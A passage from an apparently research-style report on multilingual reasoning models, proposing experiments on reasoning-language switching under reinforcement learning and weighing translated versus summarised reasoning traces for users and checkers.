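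Kirouane and Petrocheilos saved every rollout from their training runs, which would allow a first test of these explanations. If almost none of the uninstructed responses to Greek questions were in English, the model's starting habit kept it from switching to English, at least at that temperature. If English responses appeared but succeeded no more often than Greek ones, the small accuracy gap kept it from switching. If they did succeed more often, the run was probably too short or its updates too small to change the habit.

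New runs could then start from the same Greek model and change one condition at a time. Raising the temperature to 1, using harder problems and training for longer would each test a different explanation. Researchers could also train the Qwen3 model on Thai alone, to see whether training on the other languages had shifted it towards English. Each comparison would need several seeds.

### Reasoning in any language and translating afterwards

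A developer could also let the model reason in whatever language works best and give the user a translation. *CURE-Med* (2026) partly does this for medical questions. Its first stage teaches a model to mix languages in its reasoning but write the final answer in the user's language. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* suggests going further by following the internal reasoning with a short plan or explanation in the user's language.

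Keeping the reasoning in English would preserve the accuracy that Llama lost when it had to stay in Ukrainian. The main drawback is the extra text needed for translation. Translating a 1,000-token English trace into Greek would add about 2,400 tokens, for a total of 3,400, while a trace with the same number of words written directly in Greek would take about 2,400. A summary would take fewer tokens than a translation and could be easier to read than either full Greek trace. Readers in Bhambri and colleagues' study found short summaries much easier to follow than R1's raw reasoning.

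A user who wants to understand the solution may be better off with a summary, but checking the reasoning requires a complete translation, because a summary can leave out the step that went wrong. In the earlier jacket example, a summary might give only the wrong final price, and a translator that tidied the text might correct the discount without mentioning it. A translation also can't make the original reasoning a more faithful account of how the model found its answer.

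Translating the model's reasoning into Greek may satisfy an operator who only wanted Greek text to read, but not one who told the model to reason in Greek, since the reasoning is still in English.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos list translating the original model's reasoning as a cheaper alternative that they didn't test. The share of target-language words would be of little use for judging such a system, because nearly any translation into Ukrainian is almost entirely in Ukrainian, whether or not it matches the original. Researchers could instead plant mistakes in English traces, translate the traces, and count how many mistakes remain in the translations.
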